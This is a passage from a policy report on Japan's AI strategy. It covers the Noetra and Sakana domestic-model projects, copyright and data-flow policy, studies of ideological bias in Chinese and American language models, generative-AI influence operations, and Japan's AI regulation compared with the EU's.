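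He acknowledges that Japan's market share may not carry over to such robots, because their strengths differ from those of the robots it makes now. In *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), the governing Liberal Democratic Party's AI subcommittee warns that useful data from Japanese factories is scattered across companies that have done too little to standardise and share it. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are mass-producing humanoid robots and cutting prices. A Japanese robot maker may therefore gain more from agreeing with its competitors on data formats than from a better language model.

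Shiono also expects companies to use AI agents, software that carries out a task in several steps. An agent asked to book a hotel for next week's trip would find the destination and dates in the user's email, log in to a booking site and reserve a room. Most current products, such as those that write meeting minutes, only cut costs, and many customers are not yet used to paying for them. He thinks the market would grow faster if AI could increase sales, for example by selling better than a human.

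Shiono expects the methods behind language models to spread to automated driving. GENIAC has supported projects by the startup Turing and by Toyota's subsidiary Woven by Toyota. His December 2024 column *Japan's auto industry looks down the road to Trump presidency*, which the Japan Times also published, is mainly about trade and environmental policy, but he also writes in it that software now governs cars. That makes Saito's example of the operating system less reassuring.

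The column concerns the United States, a market that Japanese carmakers depend on. By Shiono's figure, they account for 40 per cent of cars sold there, while Chinese competitors are gaining market share in Southeast Asia with electric vehicles. American rules change with each president. Barack Obama's administration required fuel efficiency to improve by 5 per cent a year, Trump's first administration reduced this to 1.5 per cent, and Joe Biden's raised it again. Biden also introduced a tax credit of up to 7,500 dollars for buyers of electric cars assembled in North America. Half of the credit, 3,750 dollars, depended on where the battery's critical minerals came from, and the other half on where its components were made.

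Before the 2024 election, Trump proposed a 10 per cent tariff on all imports and up to 200 per cent on imported vehicles, which threatened Japanese companies that build cars in Mexico for American buyers. Shiono expected more such changes and thought carmakers would have to adapt quickly. The industry, he wrote, was moving from hybrids to electric cars at a pace "neither too fast nor too slow". His advice is sensible but hard to follow, since a company has to choose the site of a battery plant years before it knows the rules. Selling both hybrids and electric cars keeps a company's options open but means paying to develop both.

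Shiono suggests that the Japanese government could prioritize technologies for which its allies need Japan. It could also cooperate more with allies other than the United States, so that it depends less on what Washington decides to share. This advice applies the idea of strategic indispensability to relations with a friendly country.

### What Japan had done by late 2026

The government has since combined the two approaches. It adopted its first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, and the cabinet approved a second on 14 July 2026, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). In the draft of the second plan, officials focus on "vertical AI", systems for a particular industry or public service, and "physical AI", which controls machines. They expect public and private investment by fiscal 2040 to reach 23.1 trillion yen for vertical AI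 and 10.5 trillion yen for physical AI. They admit that Japan fell further behind growing economies in AI use and private investment up to 2025.

This emphasis on applications is close to Saito's advice. The draft also includes much of what Shiono recommends, including Japanese-language data, a domestic model for robots and greater autonomy in defence, public administration and critical infrastructure. Officials call the goal open "AI sovereignty", meaning that Japan works with partners but avoids heavy dependence on any one country or company. The Liberal Democratic Party had used similar language in its May white paper, calling a policy limited to owning a domestic general-purpose model "strategically insufficient". Civil servants are already trying this approach with Gennai, a government AI service for about 180,000 staff, which officials want to run on a choice of models, including Japanese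 ones.

The largest domestic project belongs to Noetra, a company that SoftBank, NEC, Honda and Sony founded in April 2026. SoftBank and NEC plan to build the model. Honda plans to use it in automated driving and robots, and Sony in games, entertainment and chips. The model is meant to have about 1 trillion parameters by 2030, roughly 140 times as many as the larger tsuzumi, according to 邵南 and 李迅典's *试图改变落后局面,受到多重因素制约,日企联手开发本土AI基础模型* (2026). Experts told their newspaper, the Chinese state-run Global Times, that the venture would do little to fix the main weaknesses of Japanese AI. A Chinese state newspaper has reason to play down a rival, but Shiono and Saito also describe serious weaknesses.

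TechNews' *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」* (2026) reports that the economy ministry selected Noetra for support on 30 June. The ministry wants a model that can form the basis for controlling robots, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026). Chen's *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (2026) reports that the government has committed up to 1 trillion yen over five years, starting with 387.3 billion in fiscal 2026. Later payments depend on progress. The first payment is more than 23 times the 2024 request for compute, although it covers a whole project rather than just compute. Yet the five-year maximum is only about what OpenAI raised in 2024.

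Japan is still pursuing foundation models through Noetra, whose focus on robots gives it a better chance against American companies than a general chatbot would have. The focus also fits the government's aim of having 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040, reported in CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). The project still depends on American hardware. Noetra plans to use 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, according to Hsiao's *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project* (2026).

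Sakana AI has also changed course. In chapter 4, Shiono described it as combining open models instead of training its own from scratch. Its Japanese-language model, Namazu, is a tuned version of models from Meta and DeepSeek. The company has now begun work on its own foundation model, Sawara, and hopes to release a smaller version in early 2027 and a larger one later (Faisal, 2026, *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*). Customers will be able to run it on their own premises. It is meant for manufacturing, cybersecurity and defence (Stenlund, 2026, *Japans drag mot USA och Kina*), so it comes close to the autonomous development for security that Shiono recommended. Until Sakana and Noetra release their models, nobody can tell whether they are good enough to replace foreign ones.

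On 25 November 2026 the government showed the ruling party an outline of the economic security sections of its revised national security documents. The Jiji Press report *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) says Japan will declare that it aims to be a leading AI nation after the United States and China. The outline also includes plans to rely less on foreign AI and to concentrate investment in automated driving and physical AI. Officials have thus accepted Saito's view that Japan will not lead the field, but they are spending far more on domestic models than his word "withdrawal" would suggest.

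## Data, values and disinformation in AI systems

Japanese developers need Japanese text as well as processors. In chapter 5 of the 2025 report, Saito lists the small supply of such text among the country's weaknesses in building large language models. In chapter 4, Shiono traces what the government has done about data since its 2017 AI strategy, which called for more data sharing in fields such as health, transport and farming. One early project was a "translation bank", in which the communications ministry and the public research institute NICT collected translations from across Japan to improve automatic translation.

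### Data flows and copyright

Japan's best-known proposal on data is "Data Free Flow with Trust". Prime Minister Shinzo Abe put it forward at Davos in January 2019, and the G20 leaders set out its purpose in their Osaka declaration that June. It calls for useful data to cross borders freely as long as people can trust that their privacy, security and intellectual property are safe. For example, a carmaker could train one driving system on data from several countries if each country trusted the others to protect its drivers' data. The proposal is a principle rather than a treaty. To put it into practice, Japan has suggested that committees of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, coordinate policy, with working groups of officials and outside experts under them.

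Shiono supports the free and safe flow of data because it helps AI development. But it helps all AI developers, and American companies with more compute can do more with the same data than Japanese companies can.

His second example is Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which dates from a 2018 revision. The article depends on the idea of "enjoyment" (享受), the intellectual or emotional satisfaction people get from a book or film. Copyright owners earn money by charging for that enjoyment. A developer who copies a novel to extract statistical patterns is not enjoying it, so on this reasoning the copying costs the novelist nothing. Developers can therefore generally train models on copyrighted works without permission. Shiono thinks this gives them an advantage over developers in other countries and may help Japanese research.

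Rights holders object that the harm comes after training. An illustrator may lose commissions when her customers use a model trained on her drawings to make similar pictures. The article partly meets this objection by excluding uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. In guidance issued in 2024, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs added that developers cannot rely on the exception if they train a model in order to reproduce the creative expression of particular works. In 2025 the Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi newspapers sued Perplexity, an American AI search company, over its use of their articles. Those cases concern a service that answers questions from current news, so they may not settle whether training alone is lawful.

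The benefit to Japan is probably smaller than Shiono suggests. The exception does not depend on a developer's nationality, so a foreign company training a model in Japan can use it too. It also does not relieve the shortage of money and compute, which he considers Japan's main problem.

### How a model acquires an ideology

In a 2023 column for the Institute of Geoeconomics, Shiono described two ways a developer can build ideological bias into a model. The developer can choose the training text, or can use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. Developers use this second method to suppress unethical answers, and Shiono pointed out that it would work just as well to suppress political ones. If raters marked down every criticism of a ruling party, the model would learn to avoid such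 criticism even if the training text was full of it.

He expected authoritarian states to build models that matched their regimes. He thought other states would develop their own models or regulate foreign ones to prevent cultural and ideological interference.

Saito adds that bias can arise without anyone intending it, because a model picks up values from the language of its training data. Much of the best training text is in English and contains Western ideas the Chinese government does not want repeated, but restricting that text makes it harder for Chinese developers to build good models. In chapter 4, Shiono predicts that most smaller countries will be unable to build a foundation model and will use ones that do not reflect their own culture and ideas.

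In an October 2025 column for the Institute of Geoeconomics, *Trump and America's tech giants*, Shiono discussed how relations between Trump and the large US technology companies had changed. During Trump's first term, the government brought monopoly suits against Google and Facebook, and Trump accused social media companies of censoring conservatives. Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021. Four years later, the heads of Google, Amazon and Meta attended his second inauguration, and Meta had just dropped its outside fact-checkers. Shiono attributes the change partly to competition in AI, because the companies want advanced chips and few restrictions, both of which depend on Washington.

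Trump loosened the rules on AI and set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology. He also signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", "woke" being a disparaging word for progressive values. In it he argued that diversity, equity and inclusion policies undermine the neutrality of AI, and he demanded that language models avoid a liberal bias. Shiono saw this as a risk to American influence. Many democracies like American models because they reflect liberal norms, unlike models under Chinese state control, and may find them less attractive if the president interferes. He concluded that whichever country wins the AI race "will export not only technology but also the ideology within it".

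The order is weaker evidence for this than it looks because, as its title indicates, it concerns the federal government's own AI systems. It would affect a user in Osaka only if a company changed the model it sells to everyone instead of making a separate version for officials. The dispute also shows that "American ideology" is not uniform, since the president objected to values he thought American companies had put into their models.

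### What the studies of Chinese and American models found

Researchers have tested whether a model's answers reflect the country it comes from, and the result depends heavily on what they ask. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) offers the best support for Shiono. The journal npj Artificial Intelligence has since published it, according to *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026). The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, without mentioning politics. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated, on a five-point scale, what the writer seemed to think of the person.

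Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. The sharpest contrast was between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher, while the Chinese models favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because this comparison varies both developer and language, it overstates the effect of the developer alone. But Buyl and colleagues also found regional differences when they averaged over languages, and clear differences among American models on progressive values.

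*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news, each asked in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. R1's pro-Beijing and anti-American bias was strongest in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, weaker in Traditional Chinese, which people use in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and almost absent in English. The bias appeared even in some answers about culture and lifestyle. Human annotators helped score the answers, but an OpenAI model did much of the scoring, which is a weakness in a comparison with an OpenAI product.

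Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models two sets of questions that thousands of Chinese and American people had already answered. One set covers moral priorities such as loyalty, equality and purity. The other consists of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. All the models answered more like Americans. On the World Values Survey questions, the Chinese models leaned less towards American answers, but the difference was only about a tenth of the size of the overall lean (0.03 against 0.30 on their measure of similarity). Prompting in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the lean only slightly.

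In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared the answers of 66 models to a voting-advice questionnaire with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models clustered to the left of parliament's average, and a model's country of origin did not predict its position (p = 0.872, so differences this large would be common by chance alone). He then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked for a yes or no. Their agreement shifted from left-wing parties to centrist ones. A model that sounds progressive in a questionnaire may therefore not take progressive positions on concrete proposals.

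These results are compatible. Neither divorce nor a Swiss minimum wage threatens the Chinese Communist Party, so a Chinese developer has little reason to correct what the model learned about them from Western text. It has more reason to do so for Hong Kong's opposition. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Shiono's, that Chinese models reflect Beijing's position on subjects Beijing cares about, most strongly in Chinese, and otherwise resemble American models. If Chinese models won a large share of the world market, they could therefore spread many American moral attitudes as well as Beijing's view of Hong Kong.

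None of the four studies tested models in Japanese. This is a serious gap for a Japanese ministry choosing between models, since Barmettler found that some models give different answers depending on the language. The model from the French company Mistral gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on only half of the referendums, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so on 98 per cent. A ministry could begin by asking each model in Japanese, English and Chinese about the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims.

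A biased model also does not necessarily change anyone's mind, because the user has to ask about a subject on which the model is biased, believe the answer and keep believing it after hearing other views. *I understand your perspective* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. In the study, crowdworkers compared comments that had changed someone's opinion online with comments written by AI, and strongly preferred the AI versions. They preferred how the arguments sounded, but may have kept their own opinions. Most of the evidence so far is about models, so Shiono's claim that AI exports ideology still needs evidence about users.

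### Influence operations

In an April 2024 column for the Institute of Geoeconomics, *How to deal with influence operations in the era of generative AI*, Shiono compared influence operations to internet marketing. An influence operation is an organised effort, often by a foreign state, to change what people in a country believe or do. Advertisers sort people by their interests and show each group a different message, and a foreign government can do the same with swing voters or resentful minorities. Social media make this easier because users mostly see opinions like their own. Generative AI would produce cheap text and video around the clock, and could hold a separate conversation with each target.

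To show that people might not notice, he cited a University of Notre Dame experiment in which participants misidentified accounts 58 per cent of the time. The university's *AI Among Us* gives the same figure, and the original paper, *LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024), reports it as 42 per cent correct. The researchers ran three four-day rounds of political discussion on a private copy of the social network Mastodon, using bots with ten invented personalities on three language models. A bot's personality affected whether people took it for a human much more than its language model did.

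The experiment was small and rather artificial, however. It had 36 human participants and 30 bots, according to the follow-up paper, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024). The humans had to play invented characters, which the researchers described to them in the same way as to the bots. People playing assigned characters may well sound like machines, so the design probably caused some of the errors. In the follow-up, 1,095 people read threads from the first experiment and again got 42 per cent right. The larger sample makes a fluke unlikely, but the role-playing could still have caused some of the errors.

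People did somewhat better in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), where they failed to pick out the human conversation in 39 per cent of cases. Many noticed that the AI discussions were too polite and had no slang. Shiono's general point still holds, since even an error rate of 39 per cent would let many bots pass as human. But 58 per cent is a poor estimate of how often people make such mistakes on ordinary social media.

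Shiono thought Japan was vulnerable to disinformation for reasons specific to the country. In a national survey by the Japan Press Research Institute, 52.9 per cent of respondents said they did not care about the source of news they saw online. Shiono inferred that about half the public might give a personal blog the same weight as investigative reporting. That does not follow from the survey, because people who do not care about a source can still doubt what they read. Most respondents also got news from television several times a week, 87.6 per cent from private broadcasters and 72.1 per cent from the public broadcaster NHK. But he noted that private channels sometimes present anonymous social media posts as public opinion, which can spread false stories from the internet to television viewers.

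Shiono's forecast that states would use generative AI in this way has come true. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). By OpenAI's account, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. Their AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention.

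In 2023 Shiono wrote that "on the internet, quantity counts", and expected AI to be powerful because it could flood the network. The Russian claims, backed by a front institution and faked documents, seem to have spread further than the Iranian comments. Both campaigns combined ChatGPT with older methods, and people still had to set up the front organisation and get the articles published. OpenAI sees only what happens on its own service, so its figures would not include a campaign that used an open-weight model on private computers.

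Shiono wanted the government to regulate AI in political activity, platforms to watch for false information and non-profit groups to check more facts. Above all, he wanted the Japanese public to become better at judging information. Regulation would need careful drafting, because a general ban would have stopped two uses he cited that were not necessarily deceptive. Imran Khan, the jailed former prime minister of Pakistan, wrote a message that his party turned into speech with a copy of his voice, and an American candidate used an AI bot to telephone voters. Shiono also recognised a risk in education. People who learn how easy fakes are to make may stop trusting anything, including their own elections, so teaching them how to check a source is safer than only warning them about fakes.

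### From ethics guidelines to law

Shiono worked on rules for AI before generative AI became popular. He helped draft the 2017 ethics guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, under which the society's members should respect privacy, treat people fairly and take responsibility for what they build. The ninth and last article extends the guidelines to AI itself, which must follow them if it is to become a member of society or something like one. The guidelines bind researchers by professional duty, so they offer little protection against a foreign intelligence service or a company that ignores them.

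The government also preferred voluntary rules for several years, and it took the same approach abroad. As chair of the G7 in 2023, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers that October. Saito considers the process a success because other countries have consulted the code when writing their own rules. But he sees a contradiction, since Japan was promoting international rules without a firm legal basis at home.

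He therefore recommends that Japan regulate faster. He argues that a country that cannot lead in building models could become good at judging whether they are safe and reliable, and that Japanese companies could then sell trustworthy applications. He adds that regulation would help counter foreign influence operations and unwanted values in imported models. Saito admits that countering unwanted values, taken to its conclusion, comes close to the logic of Chinese AI regulation, though he thinks the difference in values leads to different goals. That difference is a weak safeguard, because a Japanese office with the power to correct a model's values could protect open debate or narrow it, depending on who ran it. The law would have to limit what the office may correct.

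Parliament passed Japan's first AI law in May 2025. Saito calls it a possible turning point from guidelines to binding rules, but the law is mild. It sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy but face no fines if they refuse. Shiono notes that the government says it aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world for developing and using AI. The law resolves, at least formally, the contradiction Saito saw in the Hiroshima process. Any advantage it gives Japan in safety will depend more on the AI Safety Institute, which the government set up to help evaluate AI, and on whether the institute has enough specialists to test models properly.

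Finally, Saito recommends that Japan work mainly with the European Union, which also trails in building models and has much stricter rules. He also wants Japan to keep cooperating with the United States on technology, and to work with Asian countries such as South Korea that also have to build AI with limited data in their own languages. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Umeda reports that by June 2025 the commissioner in charge was suggesting a delay, amid lobbying by large companies and pressure from Washington.

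In July 2026, an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, so Europe has not simply given up on regulation.

The postponement makes cooperation easier in one way, because it narrows the practical gap between Japan's light rules and Europe's. It also weakens Saito's argument for choosing Europe. He hoped that strict European rules would influence other countries, which is less likely while the EU is delaying some of the most demanding ones. Japan can still use the extra time to agree with the EU on how to test high-risk systems, so that a Japanese company selling medical software in both markets would need to pass only one set of tests.
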